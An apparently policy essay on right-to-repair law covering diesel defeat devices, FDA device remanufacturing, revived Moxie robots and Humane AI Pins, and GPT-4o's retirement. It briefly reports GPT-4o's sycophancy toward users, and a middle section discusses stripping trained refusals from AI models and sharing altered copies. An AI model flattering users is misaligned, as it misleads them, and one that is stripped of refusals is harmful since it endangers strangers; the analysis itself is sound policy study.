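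Penalties depend on who breaks the rules. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* lists civil penalties of $45,268 per tampered engine and $4,527 per tampering event or defeat device sold. These are maximums, and the higher one applies to manufacturers and dealers. At the lower rate, a company that sold 1,000 devices could owe about $4.5 million. Under its 2020 policy, the EPA focuses on businesses, presumably because one seller can be responsible for thousands of altered engines.

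Criminal enforcement against emissions tampering has eased since 2024. That year, Rudy's Performance Parts and its owner agreed to pay a $7 million civil penalty and $3 million in criminal fines. The North Carolina company had sold products for disabling emission controls on diesel trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges for tampering with onboard diagnostics. In March a court ended the company's probation early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to the company's lawyers, Sidley (2026). The government did not oppose either step.

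The department reasoned that such violations are civil offences, not crimes. CBS News reported that this theory was untested and contradicted the conclusions of career prosecutors and EPA lawyers. The government also dropped its case against a repair-shop owner while he was appealing his felony conviction, and President Trump pardoned several people convicted of similar offences. In June the White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix* directed the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to their original configuration. According to Arnold & Porter, the EPA's July letter did not expressly adopt that idea.

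But tampering remains illegal. The government can still seek civil penalties, according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*, and states can enforce their own bans. Anyone who builds a business on defeat devices today is also relying on current policy, since a later administration could return to the older view of the criminal law.

### Was the environmental argument a pretext?

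When EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced the January guidance, he accused manufacturers of having "wrongly used the Clean Air Act to monopolize the repair markets" (EPA, 2026). The FTC had made much the same allegation, quoting a Deere dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation" and citing a Deere employee who described the Clean Air Act as the company's strategy against such laws. The FTC also alleged that Deere's staff knew of EPA guidance that independent shops should get the same emissions repair tools as dealers. It added that Deere gives owners more access in other countries, as car and truck makers do in the United States.

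Equipment Dealer Magazine (2026) makes a serious argument for the dealers' side, that earlier EPA guidance had explicitly restricted access to the function that brings an engine out of limp mode. On this account, a manufacturer had to choose between following the guidance and risking a penalty by relying on a broad reading of the repair exception. Deere asked the EPA in June 2025 to confirm that temporary overrides were lawful. Tampering was also a real danger, since companies like Rudy's had found plenty of customers.

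However, Deere sent that request nearly five months after the FTC sued, so it is weak evidence of what the company believed before the suit. Dealer groups also disagree. In Farm Equipment's *Nothing's Changed with EPA Guidance on R2R Emissions Controls*, leaders of another trade group, Associated Equipment Distributors, say the guidance merely affirms the industry's position that farmers may repair equipment but not modify it. If the law was always that clear, manufacturers had less reason to withhold the tool.

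The best evidence that Deere used the Clean Air Act as a pretext is how much it withheld. Doubts about the law might explain why Deere kept the emissions override from farmers, but not why farmers couldn't install code on a planter, which is towed behind a tractor and has no diesel engine, or why only dealers could use Deere's database of repair solutions. The FTC chose its quotations to win a lawsuit, and no judge has tested them, but Deere restricted far more than the emissions risk could justify.

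### Safety equipment and the owner's own choice

Federal vehicle safety law takes a different approach from the Clean Air Act. Under section 30122 of title 49 of the US Code, a manufacturer, distributor, dealer, rental company or repair business may not knowingly "make inoperative" equipment installed in a vehicle to meet a federal safety standard. The ban does not apply if the business reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is inoperative, except for testing during the repair. A garage may disconnect an airbag to replace a dashboard, but it may not return the car to its customer with the airbag still disconnected.

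Section 30122 does not apply to ordinary owners, so a woman who disconnects the airbag in her own car does not violate it, though state law may restrict her from driving the car afterwards. The statute defines a repair business as one that offers to work for compensation, so volunteers who fix other people's Fisker Oceans for free are probably exempt too.

The difference between the two laws depends only partly on who gets hurt. Exhaust harms people who had no say, whereas an airbag mainly protects the people in the car, so perhaps the owner should be able to decide about it. But brakes and headlights protect strangers too, and section 30122 leaves owners free to disable them. Protecting other road users from an owner's bad decisions falls largely to state traffic law. Even an airbag protects passengers and later buyers, who may not know that someone disconnected it.

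The two laws suggest three questions about any change to a product: whether the law requires the protection being changed, whom it protects, and whether it works again after the job is done. A farmer who overrides limp mode to finish a repair, and leaves the exhaust system working, has repaired his tractor. If he permanently removes the exhaust system, he has tampered with it, even though he owns the tractor and saves money. If he removes a feature that no regulation requires, neither ban applies, even if the manufacturer objects.

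### Applying the test to an AI model's safeguards

An AI model's safeguards differ in whom they protect. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from encouraging a user to harm himself mainly protects that user, as an airbag does. One that stops it from helping someone design a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers protects strangers, as an emission control does. Others, such as those that block crude jokes, mostly protect the developer from embarrassment. An adult has a reasonable claim to decide whether to remove the crude-joke safeguard on his own computer, but not the safeguard against helping with weapons.

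He may not be able to remove one and keep the other. A mechanic can see which part of a tractor treats the exhaust, but a model's trained refusals are spread through its weights. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals.

Very few of these safeguards are legally required. One exception is California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, which requires operators to have a protocol for keeping their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Like section 30122, it applies to those who offer a service to the public, not to someone running a model alone at home. The United States has no general law for AI models that, like the Clean Air Act, sets approved configurations and bans departing from them. Someone who removes a refusal from a model on his own computer will therefore usually break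 no tampering law, although he remains liable for what he does with the model.

Federal law forbids a farmer to disable the exhaust treatment on even one tractor, but it has no similar rule against removing a capable AI model's refusal to help with weapons. That leaves the people whom such a model could help someone harm without similar protection. There is good reason to be cautious in drafting a statute, because regulators can measure nitrogen oxides and have agreed limits for them, but there is no agreed standard for how reliably a model should refuse.

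The repair exception would also be harder to apply to a model. Suppose a hospital's engineer switches off a filter to find out whether the filter or the model is causing wrong answers, then switches it back on. This closely resembles a temporary emissions override and seems just as harmless if nobody else uses the model in between. If she instead fine-tunes the model to correct the answers, she has no certified configuration to return to, and she can't confirm that the refusals still work by checking that a part is in place. She would have to test the model's behaviour before and after. The EPA's "reasonable basis" policy suggests a workable standard, because it requires documented grounds, such as test results, rather than proof that nothing has changed.

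Leaving individuals alone would work less well as an enforcement policy for AI models. A farmer who tampers with his tractor pollutes with only that tractor, so it makes sense to pursue the companies that sell defeat devices by the thousand. But someone who strips the safeguards from a model can upload the result for anyone to copy for free. Even without a business or customers, he could spread as many altered copies as a large company sells defeat devices.

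AI developers also have commercial reasons to keep control of their products, so owners of abandoned AI devices should expect to hear the safety argument and examine it as the FTC examined Deere's. The danger of weapons advice may justify withholding a powerful model's weights after support ends, but it would not justify a lock that stops the owner of a smart speaker from connecting it to another company's model with that company's safeguards intact.

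## Medical devices: when a repair counts as making a new device

The Argus II was an implant that let some blind people make out patches of light and dark. A camera on a pair of glasses fed a small processor that the user wore, and the processor sent signals wirelessly to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people worldwide received one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. The maker, Second Sight Medical Products, began phasing the implant out in 2019 and nearly collapsed financially soon afterwards. By early 2022 it was planning a merger and a change of business.

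These users were worse off than the Fisker owners. The implant could fail without warning. Science Friday recounts that Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when she heard a few beeps and lost the artificial vision she had used for four years. Replacing a part inside the eye requires surgery, but the glasses and processor are outside the body, so users could at least look for spares. An investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that a Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, broke his processor and found replacement equipment by appealing to other patients and doctors. Another user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan, but his doctors couldn't get the company's advice on whether an MRI was safe with the implant, so they settled for a CT scan.

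When the spares run out, an engineer might offer to build new processors for the remaining Argus II users, perhaps with a sharper picture. In the United States, her legal position depends on whether she is repairing the device or making a new one.

### Servicing and remanufacturing

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes servicing from remanufacturing. Servicing returns a device to its maker's safety and performance specifications for its original use. Remanufacturing is any work on a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. A remanufacturer takes on a manufacturer's duties, including registering with the FDA, running a quality system and reporting injuries, and may also need the agency's clearance before supplying the changed device.

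The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024), explains how the agency decides whether a repair changes a device enough to count as making a new one. A change is significant if it takes the device outside the maker's specifications, introduces a new risk or significantly alters an existing one. The repairer's name for the work does not affect this test. AdvaMed (2020), the device makers' trade association, had argued to the FDA that independent firms use several names for what they do and that the rules should cover similar activities whatever they are called.

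A hospital's patient monitor, which tracks vital signs and sounds an alarm, shows how the test works on hardware. The repair company iFixit's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) describes a technician who replaces the monitor's failed battery and then needs restricted software to run tests, calibrate the new part or clear an error. If the new battery matches the old one in voltage, capacity and heat, the monitor's use, performance and risks stay the same, and the technician has serviced it. If she instead fits a different type of battery that lasts twice as long but can overheat, the monitor's use is unchanged and its performance is arguably better, but she has introduced a fire risk. She has then remanufactured the monitor, unless testing shows that the risk is insignificant.

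Suppose the same monitor keeps freezing and the technician reinstalls the maker's own software. That is servicing. If nurses complain about false alarms and she rewrites the program to wait 20 seconds before sounding the alarm, that is remanufacturing, even if the hospital asked for the change and the nurses prefer it. The monitor still has its original use, but a patient who stops breathing now waits longer for help.

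The FDA expects many software changes by outsiders to count as remanufacturing, because a small edit can affect parts of a program that the editor never looked at. It lists software work that probably doesn't count, including running diagnostics, reinstalling the maker's software, returning to an earlier configuration and installing security updates that the maker has authorised. Most of this list doesn't help once the maker has gone. An outsider who writes a security patch for an abandoned monitor has nobody to authorise it, so she has to show through her own assessment and testing that the monitor still meets its specifications. She may not have those specifications, since makers don't generally publish them in full.

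The engineer with the new Argus processor faces the same difficulty. If she copies the old one faithfully, she can argue that she is servicing the system. If her version produces a sharper picture, she would probably count as a remanufacturer. The FDA doesn't forbid that, but with at most 350 customers, she would struggle to recover the cost of a quality system and possibly an application for clearance. The rule protects patients from careless changes, but it may also keep a small group with an abandoned device from getting a well-made improvement.

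### How dangerous is independent repair?

In a 2018 report requested by Congress, the FDA found too little objective evidence to conclude that servicing, by independent firms or anyone else, was a widespread danger to public health. It judged that many manufacturers and many independent firms did safe, high-quality servicing, and that the health system needed the independent firms. It also found that most of the complaints and injury reports attributed to bad servicing actually involved remanufacturing.

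Device makers read the same report differently. AdvaMed's *The Fallacy of Right to Repair of Medical Devices* (2023) stresses that the FDA found 4,301 adverse events associated with inadequate third-party repairs, and dismisses as flawed a study by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, that repair advocates often cite. The number is less alarming than it looks because an adverse event report records a suspicion without establishing the cause, and the count means little without the total number of repairs, which must be enormous. The figure comes from a review in which the FDA declined to recommend new rules for servicers.

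The makers have a better argument, which is that they have duties their competitors don't. A maker must register, keep to a quality system and report injuries, while the FDA has largely left independent servicers alone. If nobody has to report bad repairs, a shortage of evidence about them isn't very reassuring. But this is a reason to require reports from servicers, not to withhold the software that would let them test their work. Independent firms complain, according to MedDeviceGuide's summary, that makers use safety as a pretext to keep a lucrative monopoly on servicing. The accusation against Deere is very similar, and here too some of the locked material, such as diagnostic programs, makes repairs safer.

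### The exemption and the makers' lawsuit

An independent technician who satisfies the FDA can still violate section 1201 if she bypasses a lock to reach the device's software. Nathan Proctor, who runs the right-to-repair campaign at the consumer group U.S. PIRG, wrote in TechNation (2024) that device makers have accused independent servicers who bypassed locks of violating section 1201.

Two repair firms, Summit Imaging and Transtate Equipment, petitioned for an exemption in the 2021 round, TechNation reported. The Librarian of Congress granted it that October. It covers the programs that control a lawfully acquired medical device, and related data files such as manuals, when circumvention is a necessary step in diagnosis, maintenance or repair. Unlike the vehicle exemption, it does not extend to modification. In June 2024 the FDA wrote to the Copyright Office to support renewing the exemption,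 but only for diagnosis, maintenance and repair (Kerwin, 2024, *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption*). The engineer's change to sharpen the picture would therefore fall outside both servicing and the copyright exemption.

Two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, sued the Library of Congress in February 2022. A district court dismissed the case, holding that the Library was immune from such a suit. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024), holding that the exemptions are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts review the decisions of federal agencies. The ruling allowed the device makers' challenge to proceed, and presumably allows others to challenge exemptions too. In July 2025 Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Library on the merits,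 finding its explanations "thorough and well-reasoned" (Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025)), and the D.C. Circuit affirmed her decision on 1 September 2026.

The dispute was about fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. The Librarian may grant an exemption only for uses that don't infringe copyright, so the Copyright Office had to conclude that repair was probably fair use. LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) reproduces the opinion, which goes through the four statutory factors.

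The first fair use factor is the purpose of the use. The makers relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, under which commercial copying for the same purpose as the original is unlikely to be fair. They argued that repairers use a device's software for its original purpose, which is to make the device work. The court accepted the Office's answer that the software is meant to operate a working machine, whereas a repairer uses it to restore a broken one. It added that repairers charge for their labour and don't sell the software. The second factor, the nature of the work, favoured repair because the software is functional and not artistic. The third, the amount copied, carried little weight because a repairer needs the whole program. On the fourth, harm to the market, the court agreed that repairs don't take software sales from the maker,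 because hospitals get the software with the machine. The exemption also doesn't let a technician keep copies for use on other machines.

The reasoning about purpose is a bit strained, because the technician changes the condition of the machine but the software does just what it did before. The point about the market is much stronger. It rests on a statement from one of the makers' own associations, which told the Copyright Office that there was "no independent market" for the software of imaging devices.

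On appeal, the makers offered a better theory. They said that the software for running a scanner and the software for servicing it are separate works, and that they license the servicing software separately. If so, an independent firm that unlocks the servicing software is using it for its intended purpose while avoiding the licence fee. The court held that the makers had given the agency no evidence for this theory, and that a court reviewing an agency's decision relies on the record the agency had. It did not reject the theory itself, so the makers could still supply that evidence in the next round.

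The court described commercial repair as probably fair use. That will reassure independent firms, but it doesn't protect them from the trafficking ban if they advertise circumvention as a service.

### The tenth three-year proceeding

Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, a week before the ruling, and the Copyright Office received 43 for renewal. Most went smoothly. Weinberg reports in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) that nobody opposed his request to renew the exemption that lets owners of 3D printers use other companies' materials. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, raised concerns about the vehicle repair exemption but didn't persuade the Office.

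*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that quotes the Office's notice at length, counts eight petitions to renew the exemption for medical devices. The Office set one aside because it consisted of two brief sentences. The opponents included AdvaMed, Philips and a coalition of film, music and video game associations. AdvaMed filed sworn declarations from device executives to show that operating software and servicing software are different works protected by different digital locks, and that makers sell servicing materials separately. The Office concluded that this evidence "may cast uncertainty on the current reliability of the existing administrative record".

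On 28 October 2026, eight weeks after the makers lost in court, the Office therefore declined to renew the exemption through its streamlined process. The current exemption stays in force until October 2027, but its supporters now have to prove their case again as if they were asking for the first time. Trimedx, a large servicing company, has already described a repair in which locks kept it from the software keys it needed, leaving a choice between the maker's inflated price and a machine that didn't work. The supporters will also need to answer AdvaMed's new claim, perhaps by pointing out how badly it fits with the associations' earlier statements about the market.

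The U.S. Copyright Office has grouped this dispute and 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten proposed classes. The Office says supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March 2027. Gayed reports that hearings will follow in the spring. Medical device repair is one part of a broad class for software repair, and comments on each part have a separate 25-page limit.

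Gayed identifies six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, software that tracks what people watch on smart televisions, two for video games, and repair. None of the six is specifically for AI systems or for abandoned products in general, although the video game classes may affect games whose servers have closed. The U.S. Copyright Office lists no existing exemption for AI systems, and in 2024 it refused one for research on AI models (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). Replying to publishers who had raised AI training, the Office said in the October notice that university researchers who may bypass locks for text and data mining under an older exemption may do so to compile training data. This helps some people build models but does not cover maintaining them.

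An owner of an abandoned AI device will therefore probably have to rely on a general class, such as those for consumer devices or voice assistants. The medical dispute should worry her a little, because an exemption can survive a lawsuit and two rounds of review and still be in doubt. Its opponents may bring new evidence every three years.

### Could the FDA's test work for an AI model?

Someone who maintains an abandoned model needs to know when her changes amount to making a new one, because she may then take on a developer's responsibilities. The FDA's test is attractive because it depends on what the work does to the product. The European Union mainly considers how much computing power the modifier used, which is a poor guide to risk because even brief fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

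A clinic might use an abandoned model to turn doctors' dictation into letters. If the clinic's engineer patches the surrounding software so that the model runs on a new computer, the weights stay the same and she has plainly serviced it. If she fine-tunes the model to recognise the names of new drugs, she changes the weights but not the intended use. She can compare the old and new versions' errors on the same recordings, and if the new version does at least as well on everything the clinic relies on, it seems reasonable to call the change maintenance. If she trains the model to suggest diagnoses, she has given it a new use, and under the FDA's test she has made a new product, however little training it took.

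The test works in this example because the model does one job and the clinic can measure how well it does it. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable specification. Its developer may publish benchmark scores, but those describe how the model performed and don't set limits it has to stay within. Its intended use is close to "whatever people ask", so hardly any change could count as a new use. A maintainer who checks a thousand answers may also miss a change in the next one. The FDA has the same worry about small software edits, but the problem is much larger for a chatbot. Regulators who applied the test strictly would class nearly all fine-tuning of such a model as making a new one, and if they applied it loosely, a maintainer could call almost anything an update.

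A developer could supply the missing specification. The FDA already lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a plan that describes future changes to the model and the tests each must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The plan doesn't allow anyone else to take over from the maker. But a developer about to end support could publish a similar document with the weights, stating what the model is for, which safeguards matter, and which tests a modified version should still pass. A maintainer could then show that she had stayed within those limits, much as a technician shows that a repaired monitor still meets its specifications.

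## Moxie and the Humane AI Pin: AI devices whose servers were switched off

A Fisker Ocean could still drive after its owners lost access to the cloud. Moxie, a talking robot for children, and the Humane AI Pin, a small computer worn on clothing, could do almost nothing without it. In the winter of 2024–25, both makers announced that they would shut down their servers. Both devices later worked again with new servers, but only Moxie's maker helped the owners.

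### What Moxie needed from its servers

Embodied, a Californian start-up, designed Moxie, a robot for children aged 5 to 10. It told stories and jokes, played games and talked with children about their feelings. It cost $799, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families and held more than 4 million conversations since 2020.

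Moxie did most of its computing inside the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* put the share at 90%, and camera images never left the device. But Moxie could not hold a conversation without outside servers. Mozilla's *Moxie Robot* (2023) says the robot sent recordings of the child's speech to Google, which returned a transcript. Embodied's language software then looked for an answer. If it found none, part of the transcript went to OpenAI, and Embodied filtered OpenAI's answer before Moxie spoke it. A conversation could therefore depend on three companies.

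In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that their Moxie robots would probably stop working within days and that warranties and repairs would end. The company offered no refunds, though it promised to try to prioritize refunds for purchases from the last 30 days if it sold its assets. Parents who had bought the robot on credit had to contact their lender about the remaining payments. Embodied's terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

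The company also sent a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. Sara Harrison's feature for MIT Technology Review, excerpted by Longreads (2026), quotes a parent who wrote that an autistic child was "devastated". Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, point out that companies often carefully design how a child's bond with a robot begins but give far less thought to how it ends.

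Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown, then asked who was responsible and whether the service should have to continue. Participants blamed the company most often, but many also named parents, developers, marketers or the government. Opponents of a duty to continue the service slightly outnumbered supporters. The sample is small, but the opposition is notable because participants had just watched children cry over the robot.

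### How Moxie came back

Embodied warned in its FAQ that Moxie's cloud functions "cannot be replicated locally". Within weeks, former members of Embodied's technical team were writing a program to replace its servers, and the company promised to publish the code, according to OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life*. The program, OpenMoxie, came out in January 2025.

OpenMoxie runs on a computer in the family's home, and the robot connects to it instead of to Embodied's servers. According to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project, the program sends the child's speech to OpenAI for transcription, sends the text to an OpenAI model with a prompt, and passes the reply back to the robot. A parent has to open an OpenAI account and pay for what the robot uses. The daily missions and reading exercises work, but some newer activities, such as Ocean Explorer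 and Story Maker, are missing. Parents can set the robot's schedule, exclude activities and write simple conversations.

The FAQ was therefore partly right. OpenMoxie removes the dependence on Embodied, but the family still relies on a remote language model. If OpenAI retires that model, somebody will have to change the program to use another, which any competent programmer can do because the code is public.

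The robot also needed a final software update from Embodied before it would work with OpenMoxie. In *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners to install the update before the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that many owners missed the update. One of them explains in Chris's thread on an owners' forum, *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, that the family had been moving house.

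Families can now also turn to Moxie Robots, which Kush Taneja set up in 2025, according to the company's *About Us* page. The company acquired the rights to the robot and is gradually reactivating old ones for $39 a month or $348 a year. It also sells leftover new robots for $499. It accepts any robot with software from September 2022 or later. It estimates that about 95% of robots qualify, so it can probably reactivate many that missed the OpenMoxie update.

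However, the revived robot has no record of the child, because the new company did not receive Embodied's data. Moxie Robots also disclaims liability for any terms that Embodied agreed to. A family that pays by the year will have spent the robot's original price again in a little over two years, and the robot will still depend on a small company's servers. Many of the old robots' batteries are also wearing out. The company says they are not replaceable and suggests keeping the robot plugged in.

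### How volunteers reopened the AI Pin

Humane launched the AI Pin in April 2024 for $700, according to 404 Media's *The Humane AI Pin* (2025). It answered spoken questions and had a tiny built-in projector. Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* mentions reported sales in the low tens of thousands, with returns "skyrocketing" as buyers found that the pin worked badly.

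In February 2025 HP agreed to buy parts of Humane, and Humane retired the AI Pin, according to Fortune's *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (2025). Owners had about ten days' notice before voice interactions and AI responses ended on 28 February. Willison's *Can I still use my Ai Pin for offline features?* quotes Humane as saying that offline features "like battery level, etc." would still work.

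The hardware still worked, but Humane had locked it so thoroughly that an ordinary app could not open a network connection. In *Adam Gastineau Looks to Bring Humane's Ai Pin Back From the Dead*, the developer explains that he spent about 400 hours on a way around this. His system, PenumbraOS, gives third-party apps access to functions that Humane had reserved for its own, and includes the beginnings of a new assistant. Hackaday's *Flopped Humane "AI Pin" Gets An Experimental SDK* described it in June 2025 as an experimental platform for developers.

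Another volunteer project, OpenPin, is closer to what an ordinary owner wants. It supplies a replacement server and modifies the Pin's software to connect to it, which restores many of the original functions, including the voice assistant, according to *The Humane Pin is dead but OpenPin wants to bring it back*. Setup requires typed commands and a small special adapter, and Salman, in *Humane Ai Pin Brought Back To Life By Open Source Hack*, puts the cost of the equipment at $25. Salman calls the revived Pin perfectly usable, which is generous given that setup, but OpenPin requires far less work from an owner than 400 hours of reverse engineering.

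### What happened to the safeguards

Embodied had controlled what Moxie said by filtering OpenAI's answers and writing the robot's activities itself. A parent also had to give verified consent before a child could talk to the robot. Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, told IEEE Spectrum that he did not want people "haphazardly putting content on the robot".

OpenMoxie lets parents do that. It has no parent app, and its chat service sends a prompt to an OpenAI model and returns the reply, with no separate check by Embodied. DeSciL's instructions advise owners to use a reasonably secure home network with a firewall and warn against running an open server with a payment account attached, but they don't cover what the model might tell a child.

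The child still has some protection. OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain requests, and a parent can read the prompt and change it to ask for answers suitable for a six-year-old, which Embodied's customers could not do. But OpenAI did not train those refusals specifically for a robot that a lonely child regards as a friend. Embodied could correct a bad answer for every family at once, whereas each parent who runs OpenMoxie has to notice the problem and fix it alone.

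Embodied's release letter gives users "full responsibility" for running the program and complying with the law, and does not promise that the program meets consumer protection rules. COPPA, the federal children's online privacy law, regulates commercial services that collect children's data, so it places no duty on a mother who runs a server for her own son. The volunteers provide their code without a warranty. OpenAI supplies the model to an adult with a paid account and may not know that a child is speaking.

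It is unclear who would have to pay if the robot's advice harmed a child. American courts disagree about whether a parent can sign away a child's claims, so the disclaimers might not block a lawsuit. Suing Embodied would achieve little, because the company was already dissolving when it published the disclaimers. Yang and colleagues dismiss OpenMoxie as damage control that shifts the company's responsibility onto families who are ill-equipped for it. They are right about the burden, but the only alternative in January 2025 was a robot that no longer talked.

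Moxie Robots takes back some of this responsibility by requiring parental consent, which it verifies by credit card, and promising age-appropriate content. But its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Notice* (2025) allows it to share transcripts of the child's conversations and data about the child's facial expressions with AI service providers. A parent has to ask the company to learn which providers these are and whose model the robot uses.

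The AI Pin was for adults, who can reasonably choose their own model and filters. With OpenPin, whoever runs the replacement server makes that choice. The loss of security may be more serious. Humane restricted network connections, which frustrated developers but also stopped malicious apps from sending out what the Pin recorded. PenumbraOS deliberately lets "untrusted" apps perform privileged operations. An owner can accept that risk for himself, but the people around him when he wears the Pin in public have not agreed to it.

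### Whether owners had to bypass a lock

Moxie had digital locks. Mozilla's review lists a secure boot chain, a series of cryptographic checks that normally stops a device from running software its maker has not signed. An owner who wanted to connect the robot to another server without help might have had to bypass those checks.

OpenMoxie's users did not have to circumvent the robot's access controls, because Embodied, which owned the copyright, authorised the change by sending the necessary update itself. Parents therefore needed no exemption from section 1201, and the developers could publish OpenMoxie without violating the section's ban on trafficking in circumvention tools. Moxie Robots suggests that owners of robots too old for its service could open them and install new software by hand. As the rights holder, Moxie Robots can authorise that too.

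Gastineau's months of reverse engineering suggest that he had no such permission. Three of the current exemptions might cover an American owner who bypasses the AI Pin's locks.

The exemption for smartphones and portable all-purpose devices lets owners run lawfully obtained apps or remove unwanted ones. The regulation's definition covers wearable devices only if they are primarily designed to run a wide variety of programs. The Pin had a general-purpose processor and a mobile operating system, which supports the owner's claim to the exemption. An opponent would reply that Humane designed it to run almost only its own software.

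The voice assistant exemption has the same requirement about variety of programs, and it covers only devices designed for installation in a home or office. It would fit a smart speaker well, but it excludes the Pin. Moxie takes spoken commands and stays at home, but Embodied kept other people's programs off it, so an owner who missed the final update could not safely rely on this exemption either.

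The exemption for repairing consumer devices doesn't require that a device run a variety of programs, so it could cover both products, but only to restore them to their original specifications. An owner who connects her Pin to OpenPin so that it answers questions again has a good argument that she is restoring it. The new answers come from a different model, but the original model was never part of the device, whose own specification was more plausibly to send a question to a server and speak the reply. Using PenumbraOS to build apps that the Pin never had looks like an improvement, so she would need the exemption for portable devices.

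An opponent could also argue that the Pin is not broken, because its own parts still work and only a service has ended. The Copyright Office created a separate exemption for video games whose servers have closed, which might imply that ordinary repair does not cover closed servers. But that inference is weak, because the exemption was based on a different record about different products. The Office has not decided the question for AI devices.

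None of these exemptions protects the volunteers when they give their tools to other people. Their best defence is the permanent exception for making independent programs work together, since OpenPin's server must exchange information with the software on the Pin. If the volunteers distributed altered copies of Humane's software, whoever now owns the copyright could sue them for ordinary infringement, which neither the exception nor the exemptions would excuse.

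### What the makers' cooperation was worth

Embodied had run out of money, yet its team produced a replacement server, OpenMoxie, and a compatible update in about six weeks. Humane found a buyer, HP, for $116 million, but its customers' pins could do little more than show their battery level. The sale may explain the difference. HP was paying for Humane's software, so Humane could hardly give it away, while Embodied had no buyer to consider. But Moxie Robots acquired the rights to Moxie after OpenMoxie was public, so publishing a replacement server does not necessarily destroy a product's value.

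A departing maker can help owners most by releasing an update that lets the device connect to a server they choose, along with a description of the messages it exchanges with that server. This help is fairly modest, because owners can substitute another language model for the maker's. The maker has to act while it still has staff, working servers and the keys to sign an update, so a legal duty that began only at bankruptcy would often come too late. A model bill that Consumer Reports and several other groups published in 2025 would require makers to disclose how long they will support a connected product, according to Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control*. Disclosure would have warned Moxie's buyers, but they would still have needed a replacement server.

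A later owner of the company can also use updates against customers. Fight to Repair describes how the new owners of Futurehome, a bankrupt Norwegian maker of smart-home hubs, began charging about 30,000 existing customers $117 a year. For those who did not pay, an update disabled functions that had worked entirely inside the home. Moxie's new owner also updates old robots when it reactivates them, so before accepting reactivation, a parent who already runs OpenMoxie should find out whether she can return to it afterward.

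## GPT-4o: a hosted model is retired and its users have nothing to repair

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The model ran entirely on OpenAI's computers, so its users had only an account, while families with a Moxie robot could still connect it to another server after its maker closed. OpenAI was still in business when it withdrew GPT-4o.

### Two withdrawals in six months

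When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that there was no notice period. Once an account had GPT-5, it lost access to the old models, and saved conversations reopened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, the interface that lets other programs use OpenAI's models. Users protested, and the next day chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers. On 12 August he added that if OpenAI withdrew it again, "we will give plenty of notice."

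On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had liked in it, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. Under the same announcement, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April.

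Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000 a day. A Wall Street Journal report, republished as To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, said it could be hundreds of thousands. The petition *Save GPT-4o* calls the percentage misleading because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. The point about free users is fair. Only people paying at least $20 a month could select the model, so its share among those who could use it must have been higher. Even they had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat.

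People briefed on the decision told the Journal that safety was one reason for it, though OpenAI did not say so publicly. Officials said in internal meetings they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One update in April 2025 made this so obvious that people began baiting it into absurd compliments. OpenAI went back to the March version, which was still sycophantic.

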